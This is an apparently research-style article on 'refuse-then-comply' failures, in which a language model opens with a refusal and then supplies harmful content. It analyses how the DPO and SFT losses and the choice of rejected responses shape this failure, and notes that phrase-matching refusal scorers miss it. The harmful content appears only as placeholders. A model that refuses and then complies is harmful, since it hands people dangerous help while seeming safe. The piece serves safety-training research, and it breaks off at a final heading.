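# Refuse-then-comply failures after preference optimisation

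## What a refuse-then-comply answer is, and how models are trained to refuse

Developers train language models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. One way this training fails is the refuse-then-comply answer, which opens by declining a harmful request and then supplies the harmful content. For example, a user might ask how to carry out [a dangerous act], and the model might write, "I can't help with that, because people could get hurt. To do it, you would first need [harmful instructions]."

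Some papers include rules for scoring refuse-then-comply answers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that labels prompts and answers for safety, and its guidelines for human annotators list "refusal then compliance" among the answers that do not count as refusals. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) uses a scoring prompt that marks such an answer as unsafe. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) states the principle behind both rules, which is that a refusal sentence does not cancel help that the answer gives anyway.

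One possible cause of the refuse-then-comply pattern is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked better and one worse. The best-known method for training directly on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

### Answers that resemble it

Some answers that mix caution with content are fine. Asked which painkillers are safe to combine, a model may write that it is not a doctor and then give the standard advice. The model has not declined the request, and the advice is not harmful. Rao and colleagues call an answer with warnings attached "disclaimer compliance". If the request is harmful, a warning does not make the answer safe. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, scores a safety disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. This is also a safety failure, but it differs from refuse-then-comply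 because the model never declined.

Partial answers are harder to classify. A model may describe the history of [a dangerous device] but decline to explain its construction. Rao and colleagues count this as a refusal, either "selective" (the model answers one part of the request and declines another) or "redirecting" (it gives general information while avoiding the specific question). Scorers must decide how much detail counts as compliance. Under the *SomaliBench Eval* rule, "I cannot help, but here are general principles" counts only when the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* counts an answer as compliance if it contains even one meaningful partial step or a fragment of code. Two careful scorers could therefore disagree about the same answer. Partial answers are also common enough to matter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*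 (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with another 4%.

Human annotators agree less on whether an answer is harmful than on whether it is a refusal. When three people labelled each answer in the *WildGuard* test set, their Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm. Counting refuse-then-comply answers requires both labels, so any count is affected by the lower reliability of the harm label.

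A model can also begin to comply and then stop, which is the reverse of a refuse-then-comply answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a rubric for how refusals open and where they decline, including a label for refusals whose first words offer help. Such an answer is safe if nothing usable came before the stop. If it does contain usable content, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* scores it as compliance, even if a length limit cut it off.

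### One token at a time

It may seem odd that a model could decline and then carry on. The way it generates text makes this less surprising. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, describe the loop: the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the new token joins the text so far, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

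$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training changes.

A refusal opening such as "I can't help with that" accounts for the first few factors of this product. The model may then produce the stop token, which ends the answer, or give a reason, or comply with the request. The probabilities of these continuations depend on the refusal, which may well make harmful content unlikely, but only to the extent that training has taught the model to continue refusals safely. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time, and 30% of those openings lead to harmful content. The chance of a refuse-then-comply answer is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Training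 could make refusal openings more common without changing how often harmful content follows them.

Most refusals also continue past their first sentence, so the answer can still switch to complying. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 23% of refusals were bare, while 70% gave an ethical reason. Refusals in training data can have the same structure. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals used in safety training into a statement that declines and a rationale, and compares models trained on either part alone or on both.

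### Three ways to train on the same refusal

A training prompt $x$ might request [harmful instructions]. Developers want the model to answer $y^+$, "I can't help with that, because people could get hurt", followed by the stop token. They want it to avoid $y^-$, "Sure. First, [harmful instructions]".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only $y^+$. The model learns to reproduce the refusal token by token, and its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

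$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k})\right].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The sum has one term for each token of the refusal and does not include the harmful answer $y^-$. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.99 adds about 0.01. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update, and notes that developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' prompts.

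Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both answers, in two stages. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, people first compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ (with weights $\phi$), to give a single score to a complete answer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right],$$

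where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the refusal scores well above the harmful answer. In the second stage the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Since the score covers the whole answer, a harmful second half can in principle cost the model reward.

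DPO gets rid of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and used the fact that its exact solution has a simple form: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

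with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. That factor depends on the prompt alone. It cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt, and the reward model's loss contains only such differences. Substituting gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

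In a preference pair, $y^+$ is now the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe the usual pair for safety training, in which the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is a harmful answer. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the scaled amount by which training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The model and the reference model are identical at the start, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

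A large margin does not guarantee that the model will refuse. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a DPO run on an earlier version of their small Brazilian-Portuguese model, using pairs that set a good refusal against the model's own harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin reached 1.03, and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly. If the logged margin includes the factor $\beta$, as it does in the standard code that Lambert reproduces, the refusal had become about 30,000 times more probable relative to the harmful answer on a typical pair ($e^{10.3}$). Yet the model refused none of 16 unseen harmful requests. The margin compares two fixed texts, as Menezes and colleagues point out, whereas what a user sees depends on the tokens the model generates freely, starting with the first.

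### Counting the failure

Three rates describe how a model handles a set of harmful requests. The *refusal-opening rate* is the share of all answers that open with a refusal. The *harm rate* is the share of all answers that contain harmful content, however they open. The *post-refusal harm rate* is the share of answers opening with a refusal that go on to include harmful content.

Suppose model A receives 100 harmful requests and opens with a refusal 90 times, but 27 of those 90 answers go on to supply the harmful content. Anyone who checks only the openings will report a 90% refusal rate, even though 30% of those refusals failed. Suppose also that model B refuses far less often but almost never supplies the harmful content after refusing.

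| Invented counts for 100 harmful requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal openings | 90 | 40 |
| Refusal openings that end in harmful content | 27 | 2 |
| Other answers with harmful content | 10 | 60 |
| Refusal-opening rate | 90% | 40% |
| Harm rate | 37% | 62% |
| Post-refusal harm rate | 30% | 5% |

Model A is safer than Model B overall but has a much higher post-refusal harm rate. If A were B after more training, the training would have made the model safer overall but its refusals less reliable. Even then, the model might be no worse at sticking to the refusals it already gave. The 50 newly refused requests might be the ones it was most likely to answer, and they could account for all of the increase.

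Some existing evaluations measure the first two rates separately. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, uses one scoring prompt to check whether an answer begins with a refusal and another to check whether its content is unsafe. Comparing the two labels for each answer would give the third rate. Many evaluations report only a single "refusal rate", whose meaning depends on the scorer. One of the two protocols in *SafeSteer* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", so a refuse-then-comply answer would count as a success. The other uses a judge model to assess whether the answer declines *instead of* answering, which is the right question, though judge models also make errors.

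The *Manacá* project shows how easily an evaluation could miss this failure. After DPO had failed, Menezes and colleagues turned to SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful and general examples. A heuristic then counted 212 refusals in 218 answers to harmful requests, and the researchers read the remaining six and found one real safety failure. But the heuristic would most likely have counted a refuse-then-comply answer among the 212, because its opening looks like a refusal. The result is therefore good evidence that SFT taught the model to decline, but much weaker evidence about what the model wrote after declining.

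A harm rate is not a direct substitute for a refusal rate either. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models for compliance and harmfulness. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness because models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. In the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell while compliance rose between the first and fifth passes through the training data.

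### Contrast, or refusal training of any kind?

There is reason to suspect that the contrast with a rejected response produces refuse-then-comply answers, though any training on refusals might do so. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to teach it to refuse, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This shows that preference training on refusals can backfire badly, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how many answers refuse and then comply.

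The SFT example contains only a refusal. The preference pair contains the same refusal and a harmful answer that begins with "Sure". Neither includes a response that refuses and then helps, so neither loss directly scores that switch. A model trained either way might therefore learn how to begin a refusal much better than how to continue it.

The two explanations are hard to distinguish in practice because DPO usually follows SFT, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference model whenever one is available. A DPO-trained model that refuses and then complies may therefore have learned to do so during SFT. The cleanest test would train the same starting model with each method, using the same prompts and chosen refusals, with rejected responses added only for DPO, and compare all three rates before and after training.

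## What the losses teach at each point in the answer

A training step changes the model's weights according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes with each weight. The SFT and DPO losses apply to whole answers, but their gradients split into one term per token. These terms show where in an answer each method trains the model.

### The DPO gradient, token by token

Write $m$ for a pair's margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived when they introduced DPO:

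$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities appear only inside $m$, not in the brackets. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the refusal's probability and the second lowers the harmful answer's.

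The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 1/2, and that the weight falls continuously as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues included the weight to concentrate training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When they tried a version without it, the model could degenerate into repeating one word.

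The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}) - \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_k \mid x, y^-_{<k})\right].$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a theoretical basis for this split. They treat the text so far as a state and the next token as an action, with the stop token leading to the final state, and they recover the DPO loss as a sum of per-token terms. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a single $\beta$ multiplies every token in the same gradient. The gradient weight is also the same across the whole pair, so the word that declines, a comma and the stop token all get the same multiplier,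 $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

The SFT gradient on the same refusal is simpler:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}).$$

The SFT gradient on the refusal is the first sum in the DPO gradient with its multiplier set to 1. A DPO step is therefore a scaled-down SFT step towards the refusal, plus a step away from the harmful answer scaled by the same factor.

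Equal multipliers don't produce equal effects, because the gradients being multiplied differ in size. *ConfPO* (2025) measured the size of each token's gradient in Llama-3-Base 8B and found that a few tokens had far larger gradients than the rest, in both preferred and rejected answers. The measurement used only ten sampled sentences for each kind of answer, and it doesn't establish that the large gradients occur in the opening.

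### Where harmful content would follow a refusal

Each term in these sums concerns one token given the specific text before it. In the running example, the chosen response is "I can't help with that, because people could get hurt." followed by the stop token, and the rejected response is "Sure. First, [harmful instructions]". A refuse-then-comply answer would begin with that full refusal and continue, "To do it, [harmful instructions]".

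| Text so far | Next token | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | "I" | Raises it | Raises it |
| Prompt only | "Sure" | Lowers it through competition | Lowers it |
| Part of the refusal | Next refusal token | Raises it | Raises it |
| "Sure. First," | Harmful content | No term | Lowers it |
| The complete refusal | Stop token | Raises it | Raises it |
| The complete refusal | "To" | Lowers it through competition | Lowers it through competition |
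| The refusal, then "To do it," | Harmful content | No term | No term |

Each entry gives the direction in which that term alone pushes. "Competition" refers to how a model computes probabilities. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A term that raises the log-probability of token $k$ pushes that token's logit up by $1-p_k$ and every other token $j$'s logit down by $p_j$, where $p$ is the current probability. For example, if the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.6 and "To" a probability of 0.1 after the complete refusal, the stop-token term pushes the stop token's logit up by 0.4 and that of "To" down by 0.1, before any multiplier.

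Both methods therefore train against the switch at the point where it would happen. But once the model has written "To", the text so far appears in neither training answer, so neither loss has a term for what comes next. DPO lowers the probability of [harmful instructions], but only after "Sure. First,". Whether that also makes them less likely after a refusal depends on how the network generalises from one context to the other.

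If the model opens with a differently worded refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I won't assist", the training pair has no stop-token term for that exact text either.

The gap comes from the choice of response pair as much as from the loss. *TAB-PO* (2026), which deals with structured outputs such as annotations, shows that when two answers share an opening, their DPO terms cancel exactly until the first token at which they differ. If the rejected response started with the same refusal as the chosen one and then complied, the whole contrast would therefore fall at the switch and after it. The usual pair, a refusal and a direct harmful answer, already differs at the first token.

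SFT has the same gap in the last row of the table, and it also lacks the terms that lower the probability of harmful content after a harmful opening. If we count only the terms, DPO gives the model more information about harmful content than SFT does, so the argument that DPO is worse at this point must depend on the multiplier.

### How the margin saturates

The multiplier depends on the total change in both answers, regardless of where in them it occurs. Training could therefore leave most of a pair untouched, as an invented example shows. In this example, $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' implementation. Training raises the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.02 to 0.98, which increases its log-probability by $\ln(0.98/0.02) = \ln 49$, or about 3.9 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). It also lowers the log-probability of each of the harmful answer's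 first five tokens by 5.2 nats, which divides each token's probability by about 180. The probabilities of all later tokens in both answers stay the same.

These changes can happen together. "I" and "Sure" compete for the same position, and if "Sure" starts at 0.90, a fall of 5.2 nats takes it to about 0.005, which fits beside 0.98 for "I". The totals are then:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
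| Gain on the refusal | 0 | 3.9 nats |
| Fall on the harmful answer | 0 | 26.0 nats |
| Margin (0.1 × the sum) | 0 | 2.99 |
| Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| Loss on the pair | 0.693 | 0.049 |

Training has removed 93% of the pair's loss by changing the probabilities of six tokens, and the weight on every token in both answers has fallen about tenfold. The harmful instructions are exactly as likely after "Sure. First," as before training. The model now almost never writes "Sure. First,", but a refuse-then-comply answer can reach the harmful content without any of the five suppressed tokens.

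About 87% of the margin in this example comes from the harmful answer. Some imbalance is hard to avoid at $\beta = 0.1$, because a margin of 3 requires a combined change of 30 nats. A token's log-probability can rise only to zero, which is a gain of 3.9 nats for a token at probability 0.02, but it can fall without limit. Before the common multiplier, a refusal token that has reached 0.98 also gets a push of only 0.02 on its logit, whereas a harmful token at 0.005 still gets a push of 0.995.

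*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes how strongly suppressing the rejected answer saturates the margin, after which the learning signal fades for both answers, including the one the model is supposed to learn. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on models that generate molecules, shows that if neither answer's log-probability has a gradient larger than $M$, the DPO gradient is at most $2M\beta e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. This bound shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, whereas SFT keeps a separate loss at each token.

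Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, apply this reasoning to refusals. They argue that DPO stops raising the safe answer's logit once it has risen "a bit more" than the harmful answer's, and that a direct refusal term avoids this because its multiplier stays at 1. The direction of the argument is right, but "a bit more" understates the separation. Their bound on the multiplier shrinks as $e^{-\beta C}$, where $C$ is the difference between the two changes in logits. At $\beta = 0.1$, $C$ must reach 30 before the bound falls to 0.05. Their derivation also treats a whole answer as one token, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned the entire refusal from one that has learned only the opening.

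The weight depends strongly on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for a summarisation task. At that value, the changes at the first position alone (3.9 nats up for "I" and 5.2 down for "Sure") would produce a margin of 4.5 and cut the weight to about 0.01. At $\beta = 0.01$, cutting the weight to even 0.05 would require a change of roughly 300 nats. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that runs with very small $\beta$ may never reach that point, and stop improving because their updates are weak rather than because the loss has saturated.

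Saturation is therefore worth checking in each training run. *Gradient-Gated DPO* tracked the gradient weight on two common preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and found that ordinary DPO saturated very little in some settings. Saturation of the kind in the example probably wasn't the main reason the DPO run of Menezes and colleagues failed, because a pair at their reported margin of 1.03 still has a weight of 0.26, more than half the starting value.

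The algebra also does not require the change to happen in the opening. A 200-token harmful answer could lose the same 26 nats by losing 0.13 nats at every token. The margin would be identical, but the model would have learned something about the whole answer. A developer therefore has to look at the per-token changes to know whether the change was in the opening or spread across the answer.

### The stop token after a refusal

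For refuse-then-comply answers, saturation would matter most at the stop token, because its term is the one that opposes continuing after a complete refusal. Suppose the stop token's probability is 0.6 both before and after the changes in the example. Its SFT loss is then $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51 nats, however well the model has learned to open the refusal, since each token has its own term. The first token's SFT loss meanwhile falls from 3.91 to 0.02, so the stop token's loss becomes the larger of the two.

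In DPO the stop token's term has the same form, but the multiplier has collapsed:

| At the stop token | SFT, before and after | DPO, before | DPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the term | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0048 |
| Upward push on its logit | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.0019 |
| Loss saved by raising 0.6 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 0.0024 |

Comparing methods within a row means little, because developers choose a learning rate for each method and can offset a constant factor of 20. The important change is the tenfold fall in DPO's push to improve how the refusal ends. This push weakens because the model has separated the two answers at their opening, even though it is no better at ending its refusal than it was at the start. *TAB-PO* makes the general point that DPO sets no lower bound on the likelihood of any individual token in the preferred answer. A model can therefore satisfy the loss almost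 completely while the probability of its stop token stays at 0.6.

Two practical details can weaken this comparison. The first is the optimiser. Adam, which many developers use, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so if every pair's gradient shrinks together, the updates shrink by less. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* reports this partial compensation in its runs. But Adam can't restore the balance between pairs. When a batch mixes separated and unseparated pairs, a pair with a weight of 0.048 has about a tenth of the influence of a new pair, whatever the scale of the update. So a pair whose only remaining fault is a weak stop token will count for little as long as the model still ranks other pairs wrongly.

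It also matters whether the training code includes the stop token in the answer. If a developer truncates long answers or leaves the stop token out of the loss, SFT has no term at this point either, so it loses its advantage here too.

SFT's persistent signal also covers only the refusals in its training data. The model learns to stop after those texts and must generalise to refusals it words differently. SFT's one advantage in this comparison is that its push towards a proper ending does not fade when the opening is already good.

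### When neither method changes the later tokens

Contrast between answers may not be what leaves later tokens undertrained. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, SFT concentrates its gradients on the first few tokens just as DPO does, even though SFT doesn't contrast answers. The result is shallow alignment, in which safety training changes the model's behaviour mainly at the start of an answer.

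Their central assumption is "autoregressive consistency". For every answer in the training data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any small tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model (the model before safety training) satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon .$$

Given enough of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model already predicts the rest with near certainty. The proof then takes three steps.

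1. When one token has nearly all the probability, changing the logits barely changes the probabilities. If the logits respond to the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the gradient of a late token's log-probability is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$.
2. The SFT gradient is a sum of such terms over the refusal, and the DPO gradient is a weighted difference of such sums over the two answers. In both, the contribution from tokens after $t_c$ is therefore small.
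3. A small training step leaves the late predictions nearly as confident as before, so the bound still holds, slightly weakened, at the next step. Repeating the argument over a fixed number of steps keeps the late predictions close to the base model's throughout.

The third step needs further conditions. The proof assumes plain gradient descent from the base model, limits on the size of the loss gradient and on the curvature of the late predictions, and a learning rate small enough for the planned number of steps. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds on the early tokens. In practice, many runs use Adam instead, and DPO usually starts from an SFT model rather than the base model. The theorem also doesn't establish how many tokens count as early, because its assumptions put no upper limit on $t_c$.

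The paper claims only limited empirical support for its main assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and settled at a higher level, and the paper discusses values around 0.5. It calls this a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption and says the result doesn't literally verify it. It argues that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many different words could express the same continuation.

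That is a reasonable description of language, but it matters a great deal for the proof. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound on a late token's gradient is about $0.14C$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is $2C$, which is larger than the largest gradient any token could have under the same limit on the logits (about $1.41C$), so the theorem no longer restricts anything. A direct calculation still gives a weaker result. The push on a token's own logit is $1-p$, so a token with probability 0.5 gets about half the push of one with probability near zero. The evidence supports a tilt towards early tokens that is weaker than the near-total concentration in the theorem.

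The theorem also concerns a different problem from the stop-token example. It assumes that the base model is already good at finishing refusals. If each of the remaining 20 tokens of a refusal, including the stop token, has a probability of at least 0.99, the model will complete that exact refusal at least 82% of the time. SFT has little gradient there because the model has little left to learn. In the example, the stop token has a probability of 0.6, so the assumption fails at that position. SFT has a substantial gradient there, but the DPO gradient is small even though the model still has something to learn. Lyu and colleagues' proof doesn't account for this saturation because it replaces the gradient weight with its maximum of 1.

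The theorem makes the DPO example more plausible in one respect. If the base model continues harmful answers confidently, the late harmful tokens have small gradients too, and DPO will at first get most of its margin from the openings, as the example assumed. But the theorem covers late positions within a refusal or a harmful answer, not harmful content that follows a refusal.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another argument. It attributes concentration on early tokens to the sequential form of the loss in SFT, RLHF and DPO. On its account, early tokens receive gradient from many terms because they influence every later prediction, whereas late tokens contribute only to their own. This is less convincing as a general law, because a language model uses the same weights at every position and no set of weights belongs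 to the early tokens alone. Still, the argument also implies that SFT would share whatever weakness DPO has late in the answer.

### From the gradient to the model's answers

The terms in the gradient give the direction of each push, but tokens share weights, so a push on one token moves others. The effect on any answer $y$, including one that appears in no training pair, follows from the same gradient. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes its log-probability by approximately

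$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The dot product measures how far two gradients point the same way. When $y$ is the refusal itself, its probability goes down if the gradients of the two training answers overlap strongly enough. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this "gradient entanglement" and derive the conditions under which the probabilities of both answers rise or fall together. The margin can grow in either case because it depends only on the difference between the two. So even the entries marked "raises it" in the table of token terms are tendencies rather than guarantees.

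For a refuse-then-comply answer, the formula separates into two parts, one for the refusal and one for the harmful content that follows. The first half of the answer is identical to the chosen refusal, so any step that makes the refusal's opening more likely does the same for this answer's opening. The second half shares harmful content with the rejected response, but that content follows different text. If the network represents the two contexts similarly, lowering the content's probability after "Sure. First," will also lower it after "To do it,", and DPO will have an advantage over SFT. If the representations are unrelated, the probability of the harmful half will barely change. Zhao and colleagues raise a worse possibility. DPO has no term that explicitly penalises an answer outside the training pair, so if the pair's gradients happen to align with that answer's, training could make the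 answer more likely.

The form of the DPO loss doesn't determine which of these happens. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that DPO can represent any assignment of rewards to individual tokens, including one that penalises harmful content wherever it appears. A DPO-trained model can therefore learn the right rule, but the usual preference pairs are equally consistent with a rule that concerns only how answers begin.

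When the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a direct harmful answer, DPO has no term for harmful content after a refusal, and its push towards stopping weakens once the model has separated the pair by other means. The algebra doesn't establish that trained models produce such content. In the example, the stop token's probability of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of continuing, but the continuation might be an offer of [a support line] or a further reason for declining. If half of the continuations were harmful and the rest of the refusal were certain once it had begun, refuse-then-comply answers would rise from 0.4% of all answers before training (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5) to about 20% after it (0.98 × 0.4 × 0.5), only because the model opens with a refusal more often. If almost none were harmful, the weak stop token would just make refusals longer.

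## How the rejected responses shape what is learned

When a preference pair consists of a refusal and a direct harmful answer, the DPO loss has no term for harmful content that follows a refusal. A developer can add one by choosing a different rejected response. The table pairs one chosen response, "I can't help with that, because people could get hurt.", with four different rejected responses.

| Rejected response | First difference from the chosen response | What DPO pushes down |
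|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful answer: "Sure. First, [harmful instructions]" | "Sure" instead of "I" | "Sure", then harmful content after "Sure. First," |
| Harmful answer in another model's style: "GUIDE: [harmful instructions]" | "GUIDE" instead of "I" | "GUIDE", then harmful content after that heading |
| Second refusal: "I can't help with that." | A full stop instead of a comma | The full stop, then the stop token after the shorter refusal |
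| Refuse-then-comply answer: "I can't help with that, because people could get hurt. To do it, [harmful instructions]" | "To" instead of the stop token | "To", then harmful content after a complete refusal |

### Which token choices each pair trains

At the first token where the chosen and rejected answers differ, the preceding text is the same for both, so the effects of the two DPO terms on tokens competing for probability are equal and opposite, and cancel. This leaves a push of +1 on the chosen token's logit, −1 on the rejected token's and 0 on every other, all scaled by the usual multiplier.

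With a direct harmful answer, this contrast falls on "I" and "Sure", so the pair trains the model to open with a refusal.

When the rejected response is a harmful answer in another model's style, the pair can end up contrasting the refusal with something irrelevant. Suppose the other model begins its answers with the heading "GUIDE", which the model in training almost never writes. The pair then contrasts "I" with "GUIDE" and does not directly change the logit of "Sure", the word with which the model in training would comply. Suppose also that "I" and "Sure" start at the probabilities used earlier, 0.02 and 0.90, that "GUIDE" starts at 0.001, and that training raises the logit of "I" by 3 and lowers the logit of "GUIDE" by 3.

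| Rejected opening | "I" after training | "Sure" after training | Gain in the log-ratio between the two contrasted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.76 | 0.09 | 6 nats |
| "GUIDE" | 0.29 | 0.65 | 6 nats |

The margin grows by the same amount in both rows, but only the first row describes a model that usually refuses. The calculation assumes that each logit can move independently. In a real network, lowering "GUIDE" may also lower "Sure" if the network represents the two openings similarly. Even so, a difference in style lets training reduce the loss without making compliance much rarer.

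When the rejected response is also a refusal, the pair has no term for harmful content. In the table's example, the answers agree as far as "that", and the pair then favours a comma over a full stop. The next term lowers the probability of the stop token after "I can't help with that.", so a pair of two safe answers trains the model to keep writing after a short refusal. The chosen response never contains that exact text, so it provides no term for what should come next. This is harmless if the model would most likely continue with a reason for refusing, but it makes refuse-then-comply answers more likely if the model would often continue with harmful content. This effect follows from the gradient and is not a measured result. It reverses when the shorter refusal is the chosen response.

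### Rejecting a refuse-then-comply answer

A refuse-then-comply answer, used as the rejected response, puts the contrast exactly where the failure happens. To see why, write the change in each token's log-probability since the start of DPO as

$$\delta_k(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

The margin is then $\beta$ times the sum of these changes over the chosen response, minus the same sum over the rejected one. Suppose the two answers share their first $s$ tokens. For each of those positions, the token is the same and so is the text before it, so $\delta_k(y^+) = \delta_k(y^-)$ whatever the weights are. The shared terms subtract to zero:

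$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{k>s} \delta_k(y^+) - \sum_{k>s} \delta_k(y^-)\right].$$

Since this holds for all weights, the shared terms also drop out of the gradient. The same argument applies to the wider family of losses that Razin and colleagues analyse, because those losses depend on the two answers only through the difference between their log-probabilities.

In the example, the chosen and rejected responses share the whole refusal. After it, the chosen response has only the stop token, while the rejected response continues with "To do it, [harmful instructions]". DPO therefore raises the probability of the stop token after a complete refusal and lowers the probability of "To" and the harmful content that follows. Of the four rejected responses, only this one makes DPO directly penalise turning from refusal to harm.

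Because of the cancellation, the pair does not directly train the refusal opening. A model that answers "Sure" 90% of the time would learn from it how to finish refusals that it rarely starts, so such pairs can only supplement the ordinary ones. They can also saturate like any other pair if training lowers the probability of the later harmful tokens enough to produce a large margin while "To" remains fairly likely.

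### When the label is wrong

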